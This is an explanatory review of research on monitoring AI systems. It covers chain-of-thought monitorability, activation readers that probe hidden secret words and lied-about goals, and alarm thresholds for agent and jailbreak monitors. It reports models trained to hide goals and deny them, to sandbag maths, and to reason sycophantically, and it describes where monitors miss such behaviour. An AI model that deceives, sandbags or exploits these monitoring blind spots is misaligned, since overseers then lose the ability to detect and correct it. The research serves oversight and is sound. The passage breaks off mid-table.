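- **Thyroid Disease:** patient records with 22 attributes and 10 possible diagnoses.
- **DDXPlus:** synthetic patient interviews with 48 possible diagnoses.
- **Olympic Athletes:** eight facts about an athlete, from which the model names one of 14 sports.

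They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-31B, and found monitoring failures in all four. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B.

The clearest failures involved two attributes in the thyroid data: the patient's sex and a note on whether there was a query about their use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe. In cases where the model needed its reasoning, these attributes influenced at least 19% and 24% of correct answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this influence, so both attributes scored close to zero. Age and sex also scored well below 1 on DDXPlus. Two other attributes scored below 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

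On the hinted questions, Qwen3-8B often failed to mention the hint, as models had in earlier studies. But it could choose the hinted option without reasoning, so its Level 1 score was undefined. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B scored below 1. Some of these two models' failures on hinted questions therefore can't be cases of a model justifying an answer it already had, although hinted questions are the standard example of such justification.

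A second experiment tested whether the two thyroid attributes reached Level 2. It used patients with compensated hypothyroidism, in which the hormone that stimulates the thyroid is high but the thyroid's own hormones are normal. The steps were:

1. Take a piece of reasoning that the model wrote without the attribute in the prompt.
2. Stop it at 20 evenly spaced points and make the model answer immediately each time.
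3. Find the earliest point after which the likeliest answer no longer changes.
4. At that point, insert the attribute into the prompt, but keep both the reasoning text and the model's stored internal states for it as they were.
5. Measure how much the probability of the correct diagnosis changes.

This gives the model a single forward pass to use the attribute. If one pass were enough, the change would be about as large as the total effect. The change averaged about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence must have worked through the reasoning. The evidence covers only one diagnosis and 13 or 14 patients per attribute, and effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

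### Reasoning about the influence itself

These levels may explain why Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found almost no failures. In some of their tasks, a model could act on the hint only after several steps of arithmetic, so it had to write out work on what the monitor was looking for. Diagnosing a thyroid condition also takes many steps, but none of them has to be about the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that the arithmetic tasks were at Level 3.m, although nobody measured this. They predict that reasoning becomes monitorable at Level 3.m when m is large enough, as long as training hasn't taught the model to hide or garble what it writes.

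The closest independent test, *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), supports part of this prediction. Seven reasoning models made everyday choices, such as which flight to book, from prompts that included an irrelevant fact counting against the option the model would otherwise pick. When the prompt stated the fact outright, a monitor that knew which fact to look for detected its influence in 12% of the cases where the model switched options. Detection rose to 51% when the prompt split the fact into a chain of links scattered through the text. For example, one airline operates under licence from a second company, which uses a contractor that was fined for withholding overtime pay.

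That still leaves about half the switches undetected, and the gain varied a lot between models. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. Some of the misses may not be real, because a model can switch by chance, and for the Claude models the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning. Six-link chains made most of the models reason in writing, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 needed 15 links. If that trend continues, fewer influences will require written reasoning as models improve.

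### What the experiment can't label

The excess fraction gives a rate over many responses but doesn't label individual ones. In the invented example, at least 150 of the 600 correct answers depended on the patient's sex, but nobody can say which. Running the model once with the detail and once without it doesn't identify them, because the answer may change by chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a small change in the prompt slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token, and one different token can change the rest of the text. Two identical pieces of reasoning could even get opposite labels. The experiment therefore can't supply the labelled examples needed to train a monitor or calculate its AUROC.

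A low score is also better evidence than a high one. Suppose the judge had found the patient's sex in the reasoning behind 150 of the 600 correct answers. The score would be a perfect 1, but all 150 could be responses that would have been correct anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the score is only an upper bound on how often the monitor detects the influence in answers that depended on it. They add a lower bound:

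max(0, (share that state the influence + R − 1) / R)

With R = 0.25, a share of 25% means the true detection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A share of 90% means it is between 60% and 100%, and the original 5% means it is between 0% and 20%. The two bounds can also move in opposite directions. After Fu and colleagues trained models to explain the role of cues in their prompts, a metric based on the upper bound rose by 12.5 points on one set of logic questions, while the version based on the lower bound fell by 6.2 points.

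The experiment also doesn't supply reliable negatives, meaning responses that the detail did not influence. When a prompt contains the detail, it might have influenced the answer whether that answer is correct or wrong. Responses to prompts without the detail are certain to be negatives, but they are too easy, since a monitor could classify them correctly just by checking whether the text mentions the detail. Bürger and colleagues therefore report no true-negative rate, so a model that called every attribute important would get a perfect score under their evaluation.

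They also have to assume that an attribute with a sizeable effect is a key factor that good reasoning ought to mention. But a detail might tip many close decisions without being important in any of them. The thyroxine query is a doubtful case, because the sentence about it in one patient's prompt says only that there was no such query, and deleting that sentence removes little medical information. Part of the effect could come from mentioning thyroxine one more time in the prompt.

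Finally, the judge labels each attribute as absent from the reasoning, merely mentioned, or used in an argument, and only the last label counts as stating an influence. The distinction between mention and use matters because models often begin by repeating the patient's details and then make no use of them. The judge's labels matched human labels 93% to 95% of the time. For each failure, the researchers also checked ten responses in which the judge had found no use of the attribute, and agreed every time. In their own labelling, they marked doubtful cases as "used", which makes failures harder to find. Errors by the judge are therefore unlikely to explain scores near zero.

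### What a better reader could find

A stronger language model would be almost no better at finding a stated influence in the thyroid cases, because the chain of thought rarely states one. The text may still contain traces of the influence. In a variant of the Level 2 test, Bürger and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed but let the model recompute its internal states with the attribute in the prompt. This produced only about 8% of the total effect for sex and 22% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence seems to pass through the words the model writes. A reader who knew exactly how often the model writes each piece of reasoning, with and without the attribute, could in principle detect some of this influence, so part of the failure would be an information gap rather than signal absence.

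A chain of thought that leaves out an influence would look like ordinary reasoning. In one response, Qwen3-8B called a patient's thyroxine level of 114 normal and correctly diagnosed compensated hypothyroidism. When the prompt omitted the patient's sex, the model called the same level "a bit low" and gave a different diagnosis. It did the same when the prompt omitted the patient's age instead, so this pair of responses doesn't show that sex made the difference. A reader would need many more runs to tell a real influence from chance.

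Reasoning can also look complete while leaving out an influence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether a chain of thought contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output, and frontier models did well. An argument from hormone levels to a diagnosis could earn a high rating without mentioning the patient's sex, even if the patient's sex had affected how the model making the diagnosis judged those levels.

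The model's activations might reveal more than its text, but the thyroid experiment didn't test this. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested it on questions that included a hint, using responses that never mentioned the hint. Probes on the activations at the end of the reasoning were better than a monitor built on GPT-5-nano at detecting whether the hint had changed the answer. Other probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, even when the model hadn't chosen it, so finding the hint in the activations isn't evidence that it affected the answer.

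Their labels come from comparing one answer given with the hint to one given without it, the method that Bürger and colleagues consider unreliable for single responses. A probe could also do well by detecting whether the hinted option is correct, since an answer the model would have given without the hint is more likely to be right. A hint that names an option is also much easier to represent than a slight bias spread over hundreds of tokens, so a probe that detects the hint may miss the bias.

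## Language models that read activations and where they lose the answer

A probe like Mirtaheri and Belkin's is trained for one question, which its builders choose in advance. An activation reader is a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations, so an auditor can ask what that model is hiding without first collecting labelled examples of the secret. Most papers call these readers "activation oracles", but they make mistakes, so their scores are not upper bounds as an oracle ceiling is.

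Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, built readers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 36 layers. Their method has four steps:

1. The monitored model writes a reply, and the researchers record its activations at layer 18 for every token of the reply.
2. The reader is a copy of Qwen3-8B with some extra trained weights. Its prompt contains one placeholder for each recorded token and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"
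3. At each placeholder, the researchers add the recorded activations to the reader's own.
4. The reader writes an answer without ever receiving the text of the reply.

A reader learns from activations paired with questions whose answers are known. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), the standard training mix combines answering questions about the monitored model's prompt, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations.

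### Readers that miss one word

In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the monitored models play a guessing game. Each is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to hold one secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and never write it. Cooperative models give clues, while strict ones usually refuse when someone tries to extract the word. The researchers trained some models only on the game and others on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversations.

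An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might train a reader on that model's own activations, expecting the reader to specialize in that model. To test this, Bersia and Gaintseva compared three kinds of reader. The base reader learned from the activations of the unmodified Qwen3-8B. A matched reader learned from a model with the same secret word as the model under test, and a mismatched reader learned from a model with a different secret word. All the readers trained on the same questions.

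| Prompt to the monitored model | Base reader | Mismatched readers | Matched reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Asks it to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Tries to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Asks for a hint, but the reply is a fixed neutral phrase | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Asks something unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of answers that contained the secret word, averaged over the five words, for cooperative models trained only on the game.*

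The matched readers did worst. On hints, training a reader on any secret-keeping model lowered its score by 23 points, and training it on one with the same word lowered it by another 36. The second drop was much smaller when half the monitored model's training data was ordinary conversation (73% for mismatched readers and 66% for matched ones). It almost disappeared with strict models (39% for mismatched readers and 37% for matched ones).

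Which word the reader misses depends on the model it was trained on, not the model it monitors. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On that model's hints, the base reader gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The reader trained on a leaf model lowered "leaf" to 0.011 but "moon" only to 0.239. The reader trained on a moon model lowered "moon" to 0.143 but not "leaf", which was at 0.069.

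A plausible explanation is that the matched reader learned to ignore the secret word's trace. The trace would have been present in nearly all of the reader's training activations, but it never helped answer the training questions, which were about other things. Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that readers may learn to ignore information in this way, but they did not identify the computation responsible.

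### Following the word through the reader

The monitored model's activations might not contain the word, the reader might fail to detect it, or the reader might detect it but still write something else. Bersia and Gaintseva tested for each possibility.

The first check used a linear probe on the monitored models' activations to classify each model as hiding one of the five words or as unmodified. At layer 18, the probe was right at least 99% of the time on every kind of prompt, including unrelated ones, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

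The second was a linear probe on the reader's own activations while it wrote its answer. The probe chose among the five words, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. At layer 33, near the end of the network, its average accuracy across the five fine-tuned readers was 93% on hints and 66% on unrelated prompts. On the base reader's activations, its accuracy was 94% and 70%, so the fine-tuned readers had lost very little by this measure.

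For the third check, the researchers converted the reader's activations directly into token scores. A language model's last step turns its activations into a score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens it can write. Applying that step to the activations at layer 33 shows how highly the secret word ranks shortly before the reader chooses a token.

| Secret word | Base reader | Mismatched readers | Matched reader |
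|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1 | 1 to 34 | 97 |
| flag | 1 | 1 to 13 | 247 |
| leaf | 3 | 15 to 367 | 8,788 |
| moon | 1 | 1 to 29 | 267 |
| wave | 2 | 7 to 48 | 252 |

*Median rank of the secret word on hints from cooperative models. Lower is better.*

A probe could identify the secret word from the matched reader's activations, but the reader's output step ranked it far down the list. In earlier layers, the matched reader and the base reader ranked the word about equally. Their rankings diverged around the middle of the network, and the gap grew towards the end. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore place the fault in the path from the reader's internal representation to its output.

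They also tested this causally by removing the reader's extra trained weights from six layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "wave", it rose from 0.13 to about 0.37, compared with 0.64 for the base reader. Removing them from the last six layers had little effect, so the damage seems to arise in the middle of the network and only show up at the end. The test covered only matched readers and 20 replies per word. It is unclear whether the middle layers suppress one particular word or make the reader worse at naming secret words in general, because the test was not run on mismatched readers.

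The matched readers' confidence did not reveal their errors. On hints from the leaf model, the matched reader gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86 but gave "leaf" only 0.28. The base reader's average for its top answer was slightly lower, at 0.80, so an auditor who trusted the more confident reader would have chosen the wrong one.

### What the probes had that the reader lacked

The probe's 99% is not a direct ceiling for the matched reader's 35%, because the probe had more help. It had about 2,100 labelled examples for each kind of prompt, and it chose from a list of six possible answers, whereas the reader had to find the word in its whole vocabulary.

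The list alone could make a large difference. Suppose the secret word is "leaf", and a reader gives "tree" a probability of 0.86, "leaf" 0.02 and each of the other four possible secret words 0.001. It would get the open question wrong but choose "leaf" from a list of the five. Giving the reader the same list as the probe would show how much of the gap comes from the form of the question. Bersia and Gaintseva did not do this, but when they also counted near misses such as "tree" for "leaf", the matched readers' score on hints rose from 35% to 51%.

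The labels raise a more serious doubt, because the probe may have learned to recognise the models instead of the words. The test examples came from the same 20 fine-tuned models as the training examples, and fine-tuning can leave a recognisable trace unrelated to the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this. They also report that probes trained on one type of model transferred well to others, so part of the signal must be common to models with the same word, although this check left out the unrelated prompts.

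A separate measurement suggests that the probe could succeed even if the activations didn't contain the word in readable form. Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the unmodified model's average activations from a fine-tuned model's and translated the difference into a ranking of vocabulary words. When the cooperative leaf model gave hints, "leaf" ranked 6th or better. When the strict leaf model refused to reveal its word, "leaf" ranked below 130,000th, which is worse than a typical word would rank by chance. On such extraction attempts, the probe was 99.9% accurate, while the base reader almost never named a strict model's word. The probe's accuracy here shows that it can tell the models apart, but not that a reader could have worked out the word from the same signal.

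Another weakness of the probe on the reader's activations is that it used an average over the whole written answer, which includes traces of the words the reader had already written. If a reader always answered "tree" when the secret was "leaf", the probe could learn that "tree" means leaf. The probe was already 98% accurate on hints at layer 4, although the paper says the monitored model's activations enter the reader at layer 18. If that is right, the probe at layer 4 had little information except the reader's own words. In the standard design, which the researchers say they followed, the activations enter after the second layer, which would make the early score less surprising. Testing a probe at the position just before the reader names a word would show whether the probe depends on the reader's words.

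The base reader is a better reference point than either probe because it had the same design and question as the matched readers, and no list or labels. It named the word in 94% of cases on hints, so a reader could have used the information there, and the matched readers' shortfall is an extraction failure. On unrelated prompts no reader ever named the word, and the probe's 99% doesn't show that any reader could have.

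### Nearby text and background knowledge

A correct answer from a reader can mislead too. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two ways a reader can be right without detecting anything hidden. One is text inversion, in which the reader reconstructs the words near the activations and answers from those. Training encourages this because much of it consists of predicting nearby words. The other is using background knowledge the reader learned before it received any activations. When the researchers asked readers about topics that Chinese models censor, they answered mainly from background knowledge.

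The paper tested publicly released readers on three tasks in which nearby text could not help, and they scored at or near chance on all three:

- **Arithmetic:** asked to predict a model's answer before it wrote one, the reader gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- **Sycophancy:** the monitored model changed its answer to please the user and justified it without mentioning the user. The reader could not reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning that was not sycophantic.
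- **Missing information:** given activations from a logic puzzle with a key fact left out, the reader could not identify what was confusing the model.

Readers did better at explaining why a model had changed direction partway through its reasoning. But experiments with edited text suggested that the readers' correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords.

The paper proposes two standard controls. One is to use tasks that a reader can't solve by reconstructing text. The other is to ask the same questions without activations, which measures how well the reader can answer from background knowledge alone. A monitor that only reconstructs text may still give correct alarms, but it adds nothing to a monitor that reads the text directly and uses less compute.

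The secret-word experiment partly includes both controls. A hint about leaves is a strong clue, so some of the base reader's 94% could come from text inversion. When the reply was a fixed phrase such as "I understand", which contains no clue, the base reader still named the word 68% of the time. Its 0% on unrelated prompts shows that it did not name the secret words by default.

Bauer and colleagues dispute part of the negative result. They found that readers built on Qwen models often answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a sycophancy task, a reader was right only 50% of the time, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUROC of 0.83. The reader ranked the cases fairly well but had a bad threshold, which could be fixed by using an ideal one. However, a good AUROC does not by itself rule out text inversion.

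The number of activations also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked a reader why a model was about to change its mind, the reader's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from one token and 2.10 with activations from 50. With about 20 tokens, the reader did as well as the same model answering from the full text. A low score with one token could therefore reflect signal absence caused by the experimenter's choice of input.

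Bauer and colleagues also trained readers on narrow tasks, and these readers could usually match linear probes but never significantly beat them. In an early trial, a model trained the same way on the text alone performed about as well as the reader, although the researchers don't regard that trial as strong evidence. If that result held up, a reader would still help researchers study what particular activations contain, but it would be no better as a monitor than a model that reads the text.

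Repeated sampling can filter out some invented answers. In a secret-word game, one of Bauer and colleagues' readers was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained. This helps when wrong guesses vary from one sample to the next, but it would do little for a reader like the matched leaf reader, which was confident in its wrong answers.

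### A reader and a probe on the same denials

The probes outscored the readers in the secret-word experiment, but Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found several cases of the reverse in *Telling FIBS*. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A denial counted as a lie if the model had the goal in question, and as honest if the goal belonged to one of the other models. Goals planted by this kind of training may be unusually easy to detect.

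After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes." They then gave the activations to a language model from the research organisation Transluce that reads activations, and it had to classify the assistant as truthful or not. They compared its score with that of a probe, a small neural network that combines activations across tokens and layers. For a third score, self-report, they asked the monitored model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes".

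| Hidden goal | Reader AUROC | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the reader caught | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every user as a woman | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 92% | 48% |
| Flatter Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 13% | 42% |
| Promote itself over other assistants | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 44% | 17% |
| Fail maths questions in English | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 5% |
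| Median of all eight | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 43% | 40% |

*The shares of lies caught are at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.*

The reader ranked cases clearly better than the probe for three of the eight models and slightly worse for one. The other four differences were within sampling error. For the model that fails maths questions, the probe's score of 0.63 would have been a misleading upper bound, because the reader found considerably more signal in the same activations. But neither the reader nor the probe caught more than 6% of that model's lies.

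Hollinsworth and colleagues call the comparison "not like for like". The reader received activations from all 64 layers and the whole input, while the probe received six layers and only the final question and answer. The reader is also a far larger model. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each monitored model, whereas the reader was trained only on the unmodified Qwen3.6-27B. The results therefore don't show whether the reader did better because it had more information or because it used the information better. Giving a probe all 64 layers and the whole input would help separate these explanations.

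Self-report comes close to both and needs no second model, so most of the reader's score does not depend on its access to activations. The reader's threshold is a problem here as well. For five of the eight models, it generally rated lies as more likely truthful than not, and only the ranking of its scores separated them from honest denials. An auditor who relied on its yes-or-no answers would have missed most of those lies.

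### Activation readers in production

Anthropic has developed a related tool that doesn't need to be asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers checked the findings with other methods.

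Rebuilding activations discourages vague descriptions, but it may not prevent a blind spot like the one in the secret-word experiment. If a secret left the same trace in every training activation, the second model could learn to always add that trace, so the description could leave the secret out. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this kind of tool.

Anthropic has become more interested in these methods as written reasoning has become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

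## From a good score to a usable alarm in agent monitoring

A deployed monitor needs a good threshold as well as good scores, as did the activation reader that ranked lies well but gave poor yes-or-no answers. Operators must choose the threshold before they see the cases it will apply to, and it must keep false alarms few enough for reviewers to handle.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao tested monitors in four settings. Each had a monitor with an AUROC of at least 0.87, but none met Gao's preset target of catching 80% of bad cases at false-positive limits of both 5% and 10%.

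### The AgentDojo experiment

In the AgentDojo benchmark, an AI agent does tasks with tools such as the chat program Slack, and some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. Gao's agent ran on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether it would obey a planted instruction, after the agent had read the instruction but before it took its next step. The agent's choices are partly random, so Gao had it attempt each test case ten times.

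The monitor that ranked attempts best had an AUROC of 0.922. Gao used separate cases to set a threshold meant to raise false alarms on at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. At the threshold for a 10% limit, it caught four.

Part of this contrast arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection count treats ten attempts as one case. Gao's main activation monitor, which reads only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 when scored by case and caught two of the 38 at the 5% setting.

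At the 10% setting, the main monitor caught 20 of the 38 but raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. A version that also used the text caught 22 and raised false alarms on 15 of 75, or 20%. (The two groups overlap, because in 31 cases the agent obeyed on some attempts and not on others.)

Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 bad cases. AgentDojo had 38, so Gao classed it as having too few. The shortfall hardly affects the main results, because a monitor with a true detection rate of 10% would miss all 38 only about 2% of the time, and the false-alarm figures come from the 75 harmless cases. A more serious limit is that the experiment covers one model, one layer and one kind of attack. At the 5% setting, every detection came from the Slack tasks.

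| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Whether the agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
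| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

*Monitors that combine activations with text. The brackets give the actual false-positive rate on test cases. The AgentDojo AUROC is by case.*

### From one attempt to a whole task

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless attempts, and an agent makes ten independent attempts at a harmless task. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With five attempts it is 22.6%, and with twenty it is 64.2%.

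Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, though. The rate per task would be 5% if all ten attempts always got the same verdict, and 50% if no two alarms ever fell on the same task. It therefore can't be worked out from data on single attempts, however much there is. Likewise, the rate per step doesn't determine the rate per reply when a monitor checks every step and raises an alarm at the first threshold crossing, as the monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does.

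Gao dealt with this by setting the threshold from the highest score among each case's harmless attempts. This limits false alarms per case but makes the threshold stricter. At the 5% setting, a text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. Since the thresholds already allowed for repeated attempts, repetition can't explain why the false alarm rate reached 18.7% to 20% under a 10% limit.

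### Why a 5% limit needs 59 harmless cases

Gao distinguishes three bottlenecks that can keep a good score from becoming a usable alarm. There may be too few harmless cases to set a threshold, the highest scores may include both bad and harmless cases, or the calibration data (the cases used to set the threshold) may differ from the cases the monitor is used on.

ST-WebAgentBench failed for lack of harmless cases. Its calibration data contained only 23 independent ones, and a short calculation shows why that is too few. The strictest threshold that calibration data can supply is the highest harmless score in them. Call the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed the cut-off. The threshold breaks the 5% limit only if it lies below the cut-off, which means that every calibration case scored below it. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so for m independent cases the probability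 is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident of keeping the limit, an operator needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

The operator therefore needs 59 cases. A 10% limit needs 29, a 1% limit needs 299, and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. With 23 cases, even a threshold set at the highest score would exceed a 10% limit 8.9% of the time, so Gao's procedure sets no threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm. Its false-positive rate is then zero, which a reader could mistake for success.

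An operator with just enough harmless cases still loses detections, because the threshold has to be one of the very highest scores. With 100 harmless cases, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. With 372, it could use the twelfth-highest for the 5% limit. The high-stakes setting had only 69, and the resulting 5% threshold flagged just 0.7% of harmless test requests, so it gave up detections that the limit would have allowed.

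Rules that always return a threshold avoid this problem, but the threshold may not meet the false-alarm target. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compares two kinds of rule on probes that predict when a robot will fail. A rule with a statistical guarantee returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. A rule without a guarantee always returned a threshold, but on unfamiliar tasks it met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs.

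### What an ideal threshold reveals

An ideal threshold, chosen with the test labels, catches as many bad cases as the false-positive limit allows. Any bad cases it still misses have scores that overlap with those of harmless cases, so this oracle reveals the second bottleneck. Reporting only this oracle hides the other two bottlenecks, because the ideal threshold can always be found, even with a handful of harmless cases, and it can't be mismatched to the test data it was chosen from.

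Gao doesn't report ideal thresholds, but the published rates give lower limits on what they would catch. In the high-stakes setting, the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate flagged only 2.3% of harmless test requests, so it also met the 5% limit on those data. It caught 74% of the high-stakes requests, and an ideal 5% threshold would catch at least as many. The threshold set for 5% caught 64%, so at least ten points of the loss came from the threshold and not from overlap between the scores of harmless and high-stakes requests. For the AgentDojo monitor that caught nothing at the 5% setting, the 10% threshold caught four cases with no false alarms, so an ideal 5% threshold would have caught at least four.

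For the refusal monitors, overlap looks like the main problem at 5%. There were plenty of harmless calibration cases, and when Gao removed the safety margin from the activation monitor's threshold, detection rose only from 72% to 75%.

An ideal threshold also overstates a monitor's performance when the test set is small, because it fits chance patterns in that sample. Medical screening has the same problem. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, cut-offs chosen on samples of 100 people overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire detects by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 points for samples of 1,000.

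The choice of measure also matters. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies probes that judge whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On data where the correct judgement was usually "no", an ideal threshold was 23 points more accurate than the threshold carried over from training, and eight labelled videos recovered 93% of that gap. But the ideal threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "no", so most of that gain was possible without any information from the probe.

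### AUROC as an average over ideal thresholds

AUROC equals a monitor's detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Each point in that average is a threshold set using the test labels, so AUROC misses the same problems as the ideal threshold. It also gives a false-positive rate of 60% as much weight as one of 1%, although hardly anyone could use an alarm that flagged 60% of harmless cases. It is best treated as an upper bound for an operator who has the labels and can tolerate any number of false alarms.

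A monitor could catch nothing until its false-positive rate reached 5%, catch everything beyond that point, and have an AUROC of 0.95. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this when testing detectors that use a model's internal computations to recognise attempts to bypass its safety training. For one family of attacks, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them, because the missed attacks had nearly identical scores just below the first threshold.

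Choosing a monitor by AUROC can therefore lead to the wrong choice. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only where the false-positive rate was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This shows that AUROC and detection at a low false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. It is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt at the 5% setting cut detection from 72% to 57%.

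Even a high detection rate within the limit may not help much if the alarms come late. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) compares monitors that predict whether an agent will fail its task, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms. On three of four benchmarks, two older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failing runs, but typically just before the run ended. The new monitor caught between 56% and 93% on average, depending on the benchmark, and its warnings came early enough to leave some time to act. Choosing a threshold only to maximise detection would favour the late alarms.

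### When harmless cases change

The AgentDojo false alarms illustrate the third bottleneck. For the 10% limit, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 harmless calibration scores. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, about 5% of the harmless ones, or roughly 4 of 75, should have scored higher. Instead, 14 did, and Gao calculated that the chance of 14 or more would have been under 0.2%. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark and involved the same agent, but they used different user tasks, which was apparently enough to cause the extra false alarms.

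After such a change, a probe can still rank examples well even though its threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect breaches of written rules in 20 areas of regulation. When they applied probes to a different area from the one used in training, average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in the first area gave a median of 7% in the second, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of pairings.

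The change from prepared examples to real users can be larger. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. On real users' prompts, one detector's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the monitored model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed far more attacks, because its earlier detection rates had depended partly on exceeding the 5% limit.

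Updating the monitored model can also invalidate a threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that the old threshold no longer gave the intended false-positive rate after an update, although retraining the probe typically changed its AUROC by no more than 0.01. Re-estimating the new model's average activations gave about three-quarters of the improvement from fully rescaling the activations. A team that saw only the false alarms might have retrained the probe for no benefit.

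### Monitors with a fixed number of rules

Some agent monitors use explicit rules instead of scores. A rule might raise an alarm when an agent reads private data and then messages an outsider within five steps. Such rules are easy to inspect, but each one covers only certain sequences of actions.

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, derives an upper bound on what they can catch. Suppose each attack follows one pattern and each rule detects one pattern. A monitor with n rules then covers at most n patterns, so the share of attacks it catches cannot exceed the combined share of the n most common ones:

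share caught ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where p₁ is the share of the most common pattern, p₂ that of the next, and so on. In an invented example, three patterns make up 40%, 30% and 10% of attacks, and twenty others make up 1% each. Two rules can catch at most 70%, and eight can catch at most 40 + 30 + 10 + 5 = 85%.

The bound is an oracle ceiling because reaching it requires knowing how often each pattern will occur. It also applies only to a particular kind of rule. A broader rule could detect several patterns at once, though it would probably also flag more harmless work.

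Zhang derived eight rules from attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini and tested them on agents running eight different models. The share of attacks caught varied enormously:

| Model running the agent | Estimated bound for eight rules | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
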